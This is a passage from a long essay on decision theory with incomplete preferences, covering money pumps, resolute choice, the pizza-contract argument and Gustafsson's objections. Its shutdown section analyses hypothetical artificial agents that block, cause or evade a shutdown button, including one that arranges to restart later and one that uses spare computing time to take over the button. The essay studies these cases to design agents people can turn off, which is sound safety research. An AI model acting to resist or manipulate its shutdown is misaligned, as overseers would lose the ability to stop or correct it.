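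They also prove that this rule never requires an agent to avoid free evidence. Whatever the committee learns, maximality permits the act that a given member thinks best. One of the possible values of learning for that member is therefore the value of always choosing the act he or she thinks best. By Good's theorem, this is at least as high as the value of not learning, so learning is never ruled out. Bradley and Steele think this is the best an agent with imprecise beliefs can do. They accept that staying ignorant may sometimes be better, provided that it never has to be.

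### Free evidence for a resolute agent

Their conclusion depends on treating the agent's present options as single acts, with its later choices outside its control. If we compare whole plans instead, paying is part of a dominated plan, because learning the urn and betting regardless is worth 1 under every probability function, while paying and then betting is worth 0.9. A resolute agent would therefore not pay.

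Ye generalizes the point in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*. An agent that is certain to follow the plan that looks best at the start should prefer more informative evidence whenever it is free, because more evidence gives it more plans to choose from. Someone with a weather forecast that is right 90% of the time can imitate someone with an 80% forecast by acting against it one time in eight, but the reverse is impossible. Ye extends the argument to rules that merely permit options, as long as adding options to a menu never makes an unacceptable option acceptable. Maximality satisfies this condition.

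With maximality, though, "prefer" has only a weak meaning. A resolute agent that learns the urn may adopt the plan of betting only on X. That plan's value ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so it is neither better nor worse than a sure 1. The extra information guarantees only that the agent won't choose a plan that is worse than one available without that information.

Ye takes no side on whether rational agents are resolute. The urns show that resoluteness asks for different things under the two rules.

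| Agent | Maximin | Maximality |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Learns, then declines the bet | Learns, then may bet or decline |
| Sophisticated | Pays, then bets | May pay or learn |
| Resolute | Learns, then bets against its present preference | Learns, then bets as planned, with no preference to override |

A resolute maximin agent is in the same position as the potential addict who has to stop taking the drug. Under maximality, the agent faces the coin problem from the previous section, with the urns in place of heads and tails. Declining whichever urn comes up is the dominated policy.

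### Give up ordering or independence?

Levi's theory gives up *ordering*, the requirement that preferences form a complete and transitive ranking. Maximin and most theories that accommodate Allais's pattern keep ordering and give up independence. In *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, Seidenfeld (1988) argued that giving up independence causes a kind of incoherence in sequences of choices, and that Levi's theory avoids it.

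Bradley and Steele present a version of the problem that applies to any agent whose preference between two lotteries reverses when each is mixed with a third. Suppose the agent with Allais's pattern will get a prize only if the event with an 11% chance occurs. It can choose between the sure €1 million and the 10/11 chance of €5 million either after it learns whether the event has occurred, or beforehand for a small fee. Beforehand, it prefers the gamble, but if it is sophisticated, it knows that if it waits and the event occurs, it will take the sure million. It therefore pays the fee to choose early, although it could have waited and chosen the gamble for free.

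An agent that gives up ordering but keeps independence has no such reversal. If it prefers one prize to another after the event, it also prefers a chance of that prize beforehand. The agent may pay to avoid evidence, as in the urn case, but its preferences never require it to.

Seidenfeld's own argument relies on the principle that if an agent will be indifferent between two options at a later choice point, replacing one with the other should not affect which earlier choices are acceptable. A maximin agent violates this principle. Suppose that it must now choose between nothing and a branch on which it learns the urn and then has to take the bet. The branch is worth 1, so the agent takes it. But once the agent knows the urn, it will regard the bet as exactly as good as losing 1 for certain. Replacing the bet with that sure loss makes the branch worth −1, so the agent refuses it. Under maximality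 the problem does not arise, because once the agent knows the urn, it has a gap in its preferences and isn't indifferent between the bet and any sure amount.

Critics complained that the principle begs the question against those who reject independence. Seidenfeld offered a separate proof of it, which Rabinowicz argued was invalid, and their exchange continued until 2000. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), Steele finds the argument more persuasive than its critics had supposed. In her analysis, the central question is how to model a future choice between branches when the agent is indifferent between them.

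Seidenfeld's paper appeared with two replies. Hammond opposed any weakening of the standard theory, while McClennen preferred to give up independence and keep ordering. A resolute agent carries out its plan whichever of the two axioms it gives up, so the losses are no reason to prefer giving up one over the other. But only an agent that violates independence may have to override a preference to carry out its plan.

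### Beliefs about the distant future

Since 2024, people have argued in online forums about how this applies to the long-run effects of trying to do good. Anthony DiGiovanni defends imprecise beliefs about these effects, combined with maximality. If the beliefs are imprecise enough, impartial concern for everyone's welfare gives no reason to prefer any action to any other. In a 2026 forum post with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Vasco Grilo rejects this conclusion because it relies on imprecise probabilities. Defenders of imprecision can reply that an agent may use Petersen's rule to find the acceptable plans and then pick one.

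That reply leads to a subtler objection, that perhaps every single *action* is acceptable but not every *policy*. Suppose a friend will give $1,000 to some cause, but $2,000 if you recommend it and nothing if you advise against it. You can't tell whether the cause does good or harm, so the value v of each $1,000 runs from −100 to 100. You are about to learn one new consideration, which is equally likely to raise v by 1 or lower it by 1.

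Whatever you learn, v will still range from well below zero to well above it, so you may stay silent. But staying silent after both good and bad news is worth ½(v + 1) + ½(v − 1) = v, while recommending the cause after good news and advising against it after bad news is worth ½ × 2(v + 1) + ½ × 0 = v + 1. The second policy is better under every probability function, so silence in both cases is dominated. The second policy moves $1,000 from the case with bad news to the case with good news, which helps whether or not the cause is good overall.

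However, the example works only for a narrow range of probabilities. If good news has probability q, the advantage of the conditional policy is (2q − 1)v + 1, which is positive for every v from −100 to 100 only if q is within half a percentage point of 50%. Someone with such imprecise beliefs about v probably won't have such precise beliefs about what they will learn. Giving advice also has side effects, which may be just as hard to evaluate. So evaluating policies can rule out some ways of ignoring evidence, but it is unlikely to restore much guidance when the uncertainty is this deep.

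Critics also point out that an agent with an undominated policy behaves as if it had one precise probability function. They argue that this function should then belong to the agent's set, and they doubt that any reasonable function would recommend all the choices in a life that mostly disregards the distant future. Defenders reply that the function only describes the agent's behaviour and need not be reasonable to believe. For example, someone might find every probability from 0.2 to 0.49 and from 0.51 to 0.7 reasonable, and could still bet at odds that correspond to 0.5.

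## Does a resolute agent end up acting as if its preferences were complete?

The weighted-sum result implies that an observer could mistake an agent with an undominated policy for one with complete preferences, at least if the agent can randomize. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell make the stronger claim that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them, because it would then do better even by its original preferences.

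### The pizza contract

Wentworth had thought otherwise four years earlier. He wrote then that an agent could refuse to trade mushroom pizza for anchovy, or anchovy for mushroom, without losing anything. He was thinking of financial markets, which he regarded as groups of utility-maximizing traders whose joint preferences are incomplete. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, persuaded him that the traders would complete the market's preferences by signing contracts with each other.

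In the essay's example, John and David share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Someone occasionally offers John and David a different pizza in exchange for the one they have, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. If they signed a contract in which each promised not to use that veto, together they would rank all five toppings, with anchovy between mushroom and pepperoni.

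Such a contract can be a bad deal for one of them. Suppose they start with mushroom on 50 of 100 evenings and with anchovy on the other 50. On 10 of the mushroom evenings someone offers them anchovy, and on 30 of the anchovy evenings someone offers them pepperoni.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 | 150 | 200 |
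| Both promises hold | 40 | 30 | 30 | 200 | 190 |
| John's holds, David's holds with probability 1/3 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 160 | 210 |

If both promises hold, David loses more anchovy than he gains. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to hold a lottery when the two sign, which decides whether David's promise takes effect. If it takes effect with probability 1/3, the expected amount of anchovy stays the same, and ten evenings of mushroom become ten of pepperoni, which both prefer. If David's promise doesn't take effect, the pair still accepts anchovy in place of mushroom and treats anchovy and pepperoni as tied. Either way, a single utility function now describes which offers they accept.

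The general argument concerns any three options X, Y and Z where the agent prefers Y to X but has no preference between Z and either of them. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences *strongly incomplete*. Every preferential gap that persists when one option is soured has this form. For example, X can be A−, Y can be A and Z can be B.

The agent adds a preference for Z over X with one probability and a preference for Y over Z with another. Raising the first probability makes Z more frequent, and raising the second makes it less frequent. The agent starts with both at 1. If Z is now more frequent than it was originally, the agent lowers the first probability until Z returns to its original frequency. If Z is less frequent, it lowers the second instead. The only remaining change is that the agent sometimes gets Y where it would have got X.

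Preferences that are not strongly incomplete sort the options into tiers. The agent has no preference between options in the same tier and prefers every option in a higher tier to every option in a lower one, so a tier's number can serve as the utility of its options. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent can always improve on its preferences by contract unless it already acts like a utility maximizer.

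The argument requires only that some contract be an improvement, and the one it constructs may be far from the best. One commenter imagined that offers to replace anchovy with pepperoni come three times as often as offers to replace mushroom with anchovy. The contract then lets the pair accept pepperoni only a third of the time, so the pair usually misses the full gain even when both offers arrive in the right order.

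### What the contract assumes

The most important assumption is that John and David trade myopically. They accept a pizza only if both prefer it to the one they have, and never as a step towards a better one. Yet they look ahead when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this inconsistency but suggest it could arise naturally if a designer, evolution or a training process selected the preferences of an agent that then traded myopically.

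They also assume that John and David agree about how likely each offer is, because otherwise there may be no contract that looks good to both. The relevant offers must have some chance of arriving. If nobody ever offers pepperoni for anchovy, no contract can turn mushroom into pepperoni. Commenters added that contracts may be expensive to arrange and that some choices are irreversible. For example, John would not agree to die so that David could live in return for a later trade in his own favor.

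Elliott Thornley replied that an agent with foresight doesn't need the contract. If John and David know that they will be able to exchange anchovy for pepperoni, they can accept anchovy first. Thornley's Caprice Rule requires them to, since it forbids settling for mushroom when they could get pepperoni. If they don't know about the later offer, they will never learn what they missed, so the loss gives them no reason to change their preferences. In Thornley's view, the argument therefore shows that a designer with foresight would change a myopic agent's preferences, but not that an agent with foresight would change its own.

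He also doubts that a designer would always gain from completing the preferences. Suppose a myopic agent picks A with probability p and B otherwise. Half the time it faces a tree in which choosing B would have let it get A+, so choosing A is a mistake. In the other half, choosing A would have let it get B+, so choosing B is a mistake. Its chance of a mistake is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is. If the first tree comes up 60% of the time, always choosing B reduces the chance of a mistake to 40%, and reducing it further requires foresight.

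A designer may also want to bind a myopic agent whose preferences are *complete*. Suppose the agent prefers sausage pizza to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom, and many vegetarians will exchange sausage for mushroom. The agent would do well to commit to taking mushroom, which it can then trade for sausage. Thornley concludes that the gains arise more because commitments help agents that don't look ahead than because preferences are incomplete.

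Wentworth answered that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which offers will come. For example, when John and David consider giving up mushroom for anchovy, they may have no idea whether anyone will offer them pepperoni. He thinks rules like Caprice look good because philosophers test them on small decision trees, in which most trades have no chance of happening.

Thornley responded by treating the uncertain offer as a lottery. Using the earlier scores, suppose the agent can keep A = (8, 3) or take B = (3, 8), with an even chance that it can later exchange B for A+ = (9, 3). If it would accept that exchange, taking B has an expected score of (6, 5.5). This is lower than A on the first score and higher on the second, so the agent has a preferential gap between the two options, and neither is dominated.

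This is correct for one choice, but John and David face many possible offers, and chance decides which ones arrive. In the numerical example, there are four policies that either always accept or always veto each offer. Compared with vetoing both offers, accepting only the anchovy changes John's total by −10 and David's by +20. Accepting only the pepperoni changes them by +60 and −30, and accepting both changes them by +50 and −10. None of these is better for both John and David, so vetoing both offers is maximal among the four policies. Only policies that randomize dominate it. An agent with foresight therefore makes the contract's gain on its own if it compares whole policies, including randomized ones, but foresight about each offer as it arrives is not enough.

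### A single run and different trees

In a forum exchange with Thornley, the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen compared the Caprice Rule to updatelessness. As he described it, the agent picks a maximal policy, at random if there are several, and then carries it out without reconsidering. He concluded that such an agent can't be money-pumped, has no reason to modify itself, and behaves just like an agent with complete preferences.

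Thornley denied the last point. He described an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for B+, an improved version of B. This fits the Caprice Rule but seems not to fit complete preferences, since the agent was willing to swap A and B in both directions but not to accept B+. Gillen replied that a utility maximizer might do the same if A was the best outcome available, because it would still end up with A and need not take the shortest route.

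They were using different tests. Gillen asked whether some utility function over final outcomes could have produced a single run of choices, given the agent's beliefs about the world. A resolute agent in a tree without chance events always passes this test, because it ends with a maximal outcome and one can extend its preferences to a complete ranking that puts this outcome at the top of those available. In Thornley's example, B+ scores (3, 9), and any weight of at least 6/11 on the first standard makes A at least as good as B+.

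Thornley's test is whether *one* utility function fits what the agent does in different trees. Suppose that in the Single-Souring pump the agent gives up A and takes B. On another occasion it faces only A− and B, and takes A−. Each choice passes the single-run test. But the first requires u(B) ≥ u(A) and the second requires u(A−) ≥ u(B). Since the agent prefers A to A−, the utility function would have to satisfy

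u(B) ≥ u(A) > u(A−) ≥ u(B),

which is impossible. A third participant in the exchange had asked for an agent that avoids a money pump by planning, keeps its preferences, and can't be redescribed as having changed them. Thornley's answer was a resolute agent with cyclic preferences, which takes B over A− when its plan requires this but takes A− over B when they are the whole problem.

But the test across trees has a limitation. Suppose a coin decides whether the agent faces the Single-Souring pump or the choice between A− and B, and the agent plans for both in advance. Ending with B in the first and A− in the second has an expected score of (5, 5.5). Keeping A in the first and taking B in the second has an expected score of (5.5, 5.5), which is better on the first standard and equal on the second. A resolute agent that values policies by their expected scores would therefore never plan the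 pair of choices that revealed the gap in its preferences.

By the weighted-sum result, if the agent can randomize, its choices in any collection of problems that it plans for together also fit a single weighting. An agent that makes a new plan for each problem can reveal the gaps in its preferences by choosing plans that fit different weightings, but an updateless agent whose prior covers all the problems it will meet may never reveal them.

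How an agent breaks ties also matters. Suppose it always chooses the first maximal outcome on a fixed list. If the list is a completion of its preferences, its choices will always match that completion. But if the list runs A, B, A+, the agent chooses A from A and B, B from B and A+, and A+ from A and A+, because it prefers A+ to A. No complete and transitive ranking fits these three choices.

### Do the gaps disappear over time?

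Petersen calls a related worry *trammelling*. An agent that follows his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, must sometimes reject an option because of what it could have had earlier. After enough choices, these restrictions might make the agent act as if its preferences were complete.

Petersen's answer in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* starts from Bradley's distinction between permitted, required and actual choices. He counts an agent as trammelled only if its repeated choices shrink the set of *permitted* options. He imagines a mule that is hungry and thirsty and can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but either destination was permitted when it started, and walking towards one doesn't show that the mule prefers it.

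Petersen argues that trammelling does not occur if the agent knows its whole decision tree or has probabilities for the parts it is unsure of. His rule lets the agent reach every outcome that was maximal at the start and no others, and the agent's later choices don't change which outcomes those were. He and Eric Chen defend this conclusion with a conceptual argument rather than a theorem.

The argument doesn't apply when the agent discovers a possibility it had never considered. Petersen proves several results for these cases, all of which assume the trees contain no chance events.

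*Proposition 7* covers discoveries that add no new outcomes. Suppose the agent thinks it is making a single choice between A and B, takes B, and then finds that it can still exchange B for A. It may keep B or make the exchange. More generally, if two outcomes were both permitted before the discovery and both are still available, the agent may still take either. This follows from Set Contraction, which says that a permitted option stays permitted when other options are removed.

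New outcomes can cause trammelling. Suppose the agent turns down A and takes B, then finds that it can exchange B for A−. It has a preferential gap between B and A−, but Petersen's extended rule has the agent compare its options with everything in the combined tree, including A. A− is worse than A, so the agent must keep B. An observer who saw only this second choice might conclude that the agent prefers B to A−.

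*Proposition 8* gives a condition under which this can't happen. If preferences are transitive, the agent may choose freely among the available outcomes whenever

- it can't compare any of them with each other, and
- it prefers no other outcome, available or not, to any of them.

*Proposition 9* gives a minimum number of such outcomes. It divides the outcomes into *comparability classes*, so that the agent can compare two outcomes if and only if they are in the same class. No discovery can give the agent a reason to reject a best outcome of any class, because nothing in that class is better and nothing in another class is comparable with it. With n classes, the choice therefore always remains free between at least n outcomes. A corollary adds that the agent has at least n outcomes to choose from whenever the best outcomes of all n classes are available.

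These results rule out full completion, but they guarantee only that gaps involving the best outcomes in each class survive. Among worse outcomes, successive discoveries can remove the agent's freedom to choose. If a class has no best outcome, because one more coin is always better, the guarantee covers none of its outcomes.

Proposition 9 also requires comparability to be transitive, which it often isn't when gaps come from several standards. For example, A = (8, 3) and B = (3, 8) are both better than (3, 3), so the agent can compare each of them with (3, 3), but not with each other. The outcomes therefore don't divide into separate classes. Proposition 8 still applies in such cases, but the count does not. Petersen's illustration uses pairs (s, c), where c measures how good an outcome is and the agent compares two outcomes only if they have the same s. This suits the kind of agent Thornley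 has in mind, which compares outcomes only when they have the same shutdown time.

### Gaps and shutdown

Thornley's interest in incomplete preferences comes from the problem of designing artificial agents that people can turn off. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

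A theorem Thornley published in 2024 shows why this is hard. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it itself. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, don't depend on the menu, and satisfy a weak form of independence. It also assumes that the agent prefers higher chances of preferred lotteries, reasons by backward induction, and cares about interference with the button only for its results. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it.

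An agent with complete preferences avoids both only if it is indifferent, and a small improvement to one side ends indifference but not a preferential gap. Thornley therefore proposes to train agents to have a gap between any two *trajectories* (possible courses of events) that differ in when shutdown occurs, while still having preferences between trajectories of the same length. In 2025 he named these POST-agents, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories".

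Gaps don't by themselves prevent resistance, because they permit the agent to leave the button alone but don't require it to. An earlier version of the proposal therefore adds a principle called Timestep Dominance. The agent must prefer one lottery to another if the first is at least as good given shutdown at each possible time, and better given shutdown at some time. In Thornley's example, blocking the button loses the agent one unit of utility at the first step but makes a later shutdown more likely.

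| Action | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | Total utility 1, probability 0.9 | Total utility 3, probability 0.1 |
| Block the button | Total utility 0, probability 0.1 | Total utility 2, probability 0.9 |

An agent that maximized expected total utility would block the button, since blocking it gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and leaving it alone gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. But leaving it alone is better given early shutdown (1 to 0) and given late shutdown (3 to 2), so an agent that satisfies Timestep Dominance leaves it alone. The POST version has a similar effect, because the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

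### Has the completion only moved to the start?

Wentworth objected that Petersen's results don't give Thornley what he needs. If an agent picks a plan at the first moment and then acts as though it had complete preferences that favour this plan, its preferences have in practice become complete at the start. Such an agent might pick a plan on which nobody presses its shutdown button, and then stop its operators from pressing it. Wentworth said that what matters for shutdown is what the agent does, not which other plans it was permitted to choose.

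Petersen replied that picking one permitted plan doesn't create a preference for it, because an agent that takes B from a menu of A, A+ and B may take A+ from the same menu next time. Thornley needs an agent that doesn't mind shifts in probability between different shutdown times, and this requires several permitted outcomes at the start. Petersen agreed that this alone doesn't make an agent safe to shut down, which is why Thornley adds further conditions. Petersen had not yet worked out formally how an agent would behave if it satisfied both those conditions and Petersen's own rule.

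By the end of the exchange, Wentworth had restated the requirement in terms of behaviour. A suitable agent won't spend resources to get the button pressed or to keep it unpressed, but it will spend them to improve the outcome within each case. If it meets enough different offers, no complete ranking can produce this pattern. It remains to be shown whether an agent that plans well will keep refusing. A single run can't settle this, so Petersen is right that the agent's one actual plan is weak evidence that it has completed its preferences. Wentworth's question about what the agent would do across many situations is still a fair one, because planning for them together can reintroduce the pizza contract.

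Suppose a coin flip determines which of two situations the agent will face. Interfering with the button changes when shutdown happens and also leads to a better outcome.

| Coin | Leave the button alone | Interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Late shutdown, utility 1 | Early shutdown, utility 4 |
| Tails | Early shutdown, utility 1 | Late shutdown, utility 4 |

After the toss, the agent's options differ in length, so it has a preferential gap between them and may leave the button alone. Before the toss, the policy of leaving the button alone gives utility 1 and the policy of interfering both times gives 4, whether shutdown is early or late. Timestep Dominance therefore requires the agent to prefer interfering, even if interfering has small drawbacks.

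The table has the same structure as the earlier problem with a, b, c and d, in which two acceptable choices together formed a dominated policy. A resolute or updateless agent that ranks whole policies by Timestep Dominance would not adopt the policy of leaving the button alone both times. An agent that applies the principle only after it learns which situation it is in can still leave the button alone in both. So choosing whole policies protects an agent with gaps from dominated outcomes, but it can also work against Thornley's intended use of those gaps.

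Another commenter raised a similar case without a coin, in which an agent lets itself be shut down after arranging to restart later in better conditions. This resembles the tree in which the agent gives up A for B and then gets A+. The agent forgoes a sure gain if it refuses, but acts to influence the button if it accepts. Petersen pointed out that his rule permits the agent to end with either A+ or B, so neither has become mandatory. But the rule does forbid it to keep A, which was the commenter's complaint.

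Thornley's own answer to trammelling depends on resistance using up resources. Trammelling can turn a gap into a preference, but it can't reverse a preference the agent already has, and Timestep Dominance already makes the agent prefer not to resist. For trammelling to interfere, he argues, the agent would first have to give some possible trajectories a probability of zero and later give them a positive probability, which competent agents don't normally do. Critics replied that resistance may not use up anything the agent needs. An agent might use spare computing time to take control of the button, or save resources by letting a faulty button fail. The coin example raises a different problem, because the interfering policy there is better even after subtracting what the agent gives up for it.

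Agents that can modify themselves raise a further difficulty. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to protect this preference, because losing it could lead the agent to choose y. An agent with a gap between x and y has no such reason to protect the gap. If it came to prefer x, it would choose x, and it doesn't now mind that outcome. When Wentworth noted in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* that Thornley's agents never actively prefer to stay incomplete, Thornley agreed that this remained a problem. He considered training the agent to value its current pattern of preferences for its own sake, but didn't want to rely on that.

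Thorstad doubts that such solutions are always worth adopting, because they make agents perform worse. He also questions how much the theorem shows about real dangers. He distinguishes what an agent prefers unconditionally from what it prefers given a request. For example, his dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked.

Complete preferences need not make an agent resist shutdown either. Utility can depend on what the agent does as well as on the resulting state of the world, so the agent can prefer obeying a shutdown request to any gain from ignoring it. Thornley's theorem excludes such agents by assuming that an agent doesn't care how it reaches an outcome. Proofs that unexploitable agents maximize *some* utility function don't establish whether training would produce and preserve such preferences.

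## Is it irrational to let an old plan decide a new choice?

Resolute agents, updateless agents and agents that follow Petersen's rule can all give up A and then reliably take B rather than A−. They do this because of a plan, a policy or an option from an earlier part of the tree, not because they prefer B. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues that none of these can make it irrational to take A−.

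### The lost option as a sunk cost

At the second point of the Single-Souring pump, the agent can choose A− or B but can no longer get A. Gustafsson therefore treats the loss of A as a sunk cost, like the price of a non-refundable cinema ticket. The money is gone whether the ticket holder sits through a bad film or goes home, so having spent it is no reason to stay. Likewise, A is gone whichever option the agent takes, so its loss is no reason to take B.

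Machina's mother, who won't toss the coin again for her son, seems to be a counterexample, since the earlier toss matters to her and she seems reasonable. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so her daughter getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from her daughter simply getting it. The example shows that earlier events can affect the value of present options, but in Gustafsson's view it does not show that their value can depend on something the agent could have chosen earlier and didn't.

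This reply needs a limit on how finely outcomes can be divided, because otherwise "A− when I could have had A" could also count as a separate outcome. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. A rational person may care whether a toss was fair, so the mother's outcomes differ. He thinks a rational agent must be indifferent between A− and "A− when I could have had A", so they count as one outcome.

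The comparison with sunk costs fits preferential gaps less well than it fits staying at a bad film because you paid for the ticket. The person who stays passes up an evening they would have preferred, but an agent that takes B because it gave up A passes up only A−, which it does not prefer to B. The sunk-cost argument may show that losing A is no reason to take B, but it does not show that taking B is a mistake. Gustafsson's argument for completeness requires only that taking A− is not irrational, so he doesn't need taking B to be a mistake.

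### Resoluteness with cyclic preferences

For an agent with cyclic preferences, sticking to a plan is harder to defend. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an academic in 1955 who is choosing between three contracts:

- A, a full professorship at $5,000;
- B, an associate professorship at $5,500;
- C, an assistant professorship at $6,000.

The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because a small rise in salary doesn't make up for the lower rank. But they prefer C to A, because C's salary is much higher. The dean exploits this by leading them around the cycle repeatedly, charging $20 for each swap. Rabinowicz reports that McClennen thought foresight was enough to stop this kind of money pump.

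The Upfront Money Pump, from Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), works even against an agent with foresight. The academic holds contract A, and the dean offers to leave them alone for $20, which would give them A−. If the academic refuses, the dean offers B, then C. As explained earlier, a sophisticated agent pays at once. No choice follows the payment, so the argument doesn't depend on the agent remaining rational after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which the agent pays over $1,000,000 to keep what it already has.

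A resolute academic can refuse all three offers and keep A without paying. But every plan that avoids the payment includes a step that goes against one of the academic's preferences.

| Outcome of the plan | Step that goes against a preference |
|---|---|
| A | Refusing C at the third offer, although the academic prefers C to A |
| B | Refusing A− at the first offer, although the academic prefers A− to B |
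| C | Refusing B at the second offer, although the academic prefers B to C |

The academic also has trouble choosing a plan in the first place. No plan is maximal, because for each outcome they prefer another that is available. Gustafsson considers a weaker rule, which excludes an option X only if some available Y is preferred both to X and to everything that X is preferred to. If the academic also prefers C to A−, this rule excludes only A−, because they prefer A both to A− and to B, the only option they like less than A−. The rule permits plans that lead to A, B or C, and each of these plans includes one of the steps in the table.

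An agent whose preferences are transitive but have gaps faces neither problem. It has maximal plans and, as the Precaution pump showed, can carry one out without choosing something it disprefers. In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley acknowledges that having to act against one's preferences is a major drawback of resolute choice, but argues that agents with gaps can avoid money pumps without doing so.

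### Six ways of being resolute

Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how an agent might stick to a plan and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments. Some of his objections do not apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

On the first account, the agent follows its plan even when it prefers to deviate, as when the academic refuses C while still preferring it to A. Gustafsson considers this irrational because an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about, so nothing else can count in favour of the plan. David Gauthier defended such agents on the grounds that following the plan is still better for them than never having adopted it. The academic who keeps A, for instance, does better than one who pays and ends up with A−. Gustafsson replies that by the third offer the alternative to A is C, not A−, so the comparison with A− was a reason to adopt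 the plan but is not a reason to complete it. This objection is strong against the academic but doesn't affect an agent with gaps, whose plan never requires it to act against a preference.

On the second account, the agent revises its preferences when it adopts the plan, so the academic comes to prefer A to C. Gustafsson answers that if agents must replace their preferences to escape a pump, this suggests that the original preferences were irrational. He responds similarly to evidence that people don't let traders pump them continuously. If these people revised their preferences, they seem to have learned the lesson of the money-pump argument. Revising one's preferences is also an option that the original decision tree leaves out. One can add it with a penalty large enough that the agent won't choose it, which puts the agent back in the original pump.

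These objections would apply to an agent that closed its gap by coming to prefer B to A−, but an agent with gaps doesn't need to do this. It can take B because of its plan and still be willing to take A− when it faces the same pair without having given up A. It can also refuse to pay to exchange A− for B.

On the third account, adopting the plan removes the agent's ability to deviate. Gustafsson finds this implausible, because someone who has decided to refuse the third offer can still accept it. If an agent can remove that ability, as Ulysses did with the rope, doing so is again an extra option, and one can attach a cost to it. This objection applies equally to cyclic and incomplete preferences.

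The fourth account leaves the agent's ordinary preferences unchanged but adds a second-order preference for steadfastness, which outweighs them. Gustafsson replies that the axioms of expected utility theory concern an agent's overall preferences, which should already reflect any concern the agent has for honouring its commitments.

On the fifth account, the agent cares about how it reaches an outcome. The academic prefers "A, having kept to the plan" to "C, having broken it". This makes some money pumps impossible, because an outcome described in this way can occur only in certain decision trees. Gustafsson argues that such preferences are irrational. Following John Broome, he holds that having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to keep to it. He also rejects an overriding preference for not losing to a money pump, because once A is no longer available, avoiding A− for that reason means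 honouring a sunk cost.

One could object that nothing is sunk at the first offer in the Upfront pump, so the academic could refuse to pay because they hate being exploited. Gustafsson replies that after this refusal, no one can exploit them any longer, so their dislike of exploitation won't affect how they respond to the later offers, and they will accept B. Since they can foresee this, they should regard A as already lost at the first offer.

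An agent with gaps could also have preferences of this fifth kind. For example, it might rank "A− when I could have had A" below B, and Gustafsson's objections would then apply. But as with revision, the agent doesn't need such preferences to carry out its plan.

On the sixth account, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, the agent follows its plan as long as it does not prefer to deviate. He traces the idea to Rabinowicz's 1995 paper on wise choice. The approach doesn't help the academic, who prefers C at the third offer and so abandons the plan. But it does help an agent with gaps. Gustafsson accepts that his objection to acting against preferences does not apply here, and that his money-pump argument for completeness would fail if rationality *required* agents to follow plans in this way.

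Gustafsson objects that if the agent does not prefer following its plan to deviating, it is hard to see why deviating would be irrational. Suppose that in the Precaution pump the agent has turned down B on its way to A, and now has to choose between A and B−. It did not prefer A to B− when it adopted the plan. Presumably, it rejected the plan that led to B− only because another plan led to B. That reason no longer applies, because the agent can't get B any more. Taking B− makes the earlier refusal of B look irrational, but Gustafsson holds that this does not affect whether the present choice is rational.

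### Gustafsson and Thornley

Thornley's policy is never to choose an option worse than one you have turned down. In the online discussion, Gustafsson replied that this was the Conservative Approach under another name. The two differ slightly, because a conservative agent needs a plan and has to keep to it, whereas Thornley's agent only has to remember what it has refused. However, Gustafsson's objection applies to both. If having planned to get A is no reason against taking B−, it is unclear why having refused B should be a reason.

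Gustafsson added that avoiding money pumps cannot by itself justify the policy, because an agent can also avoid them by having complete preferences. Anyone who argues that the policy is rational because it avoids pumps assumes that having gaps is an acceptable alternative to completing one's preferences. This is a good objection, but it applies equally to completing one's preferences, since an agent can also avoid pumps by following Thornley's policy. Gustafsson therefore relies on his separate defence of separability to rule out the policy.

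Completing one's preferences also demands more than following the policy. The person choosing between law and music would have to decide exactly how much pay makes up for how much artistic satisfaction, and apply the answer to every such choice. To follow the policy, they only have to avoid a career that is worse than one they have already turned down.

In his reply, Thornley is willing to grant that an agent at the second point has no reason to rule out A−. His claim is about what advanced artificial agents *will* do, whereas Gustafsson's is about what rationality *requires*. The arguments that Thornley criticizes start from the premise that such agents will avoid dominated strategies and conclude that they will maximize expected utility. To resist that conclusion, he only has to show that the agents might avoid dominated strategies without maximizing expected utility. His opponents would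 need a behavioural version of separability, on which advanced agents' choices won't depend on parts of the decision tree they can no longer reach. Thornley finds this implausible, since most people don't choose that way and artificial agents may be better than people at remembering their past decisions.

Gustafsson answered that memory was never the issue and that many people may be irrational. He saw no reason why artificial agents should be less likely than other agents to choose by the consequences still open to them. But Thornley's claim is about what agents might do, so it doesn't depend on their having a *reason* to take B. Gustafsson's argument does not make it irrational to take B after giving up A, so an agent could do so every time without making a mistake. This doesn't show that taking A− instead would be a mistake.

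### If sticking to the plan is optional

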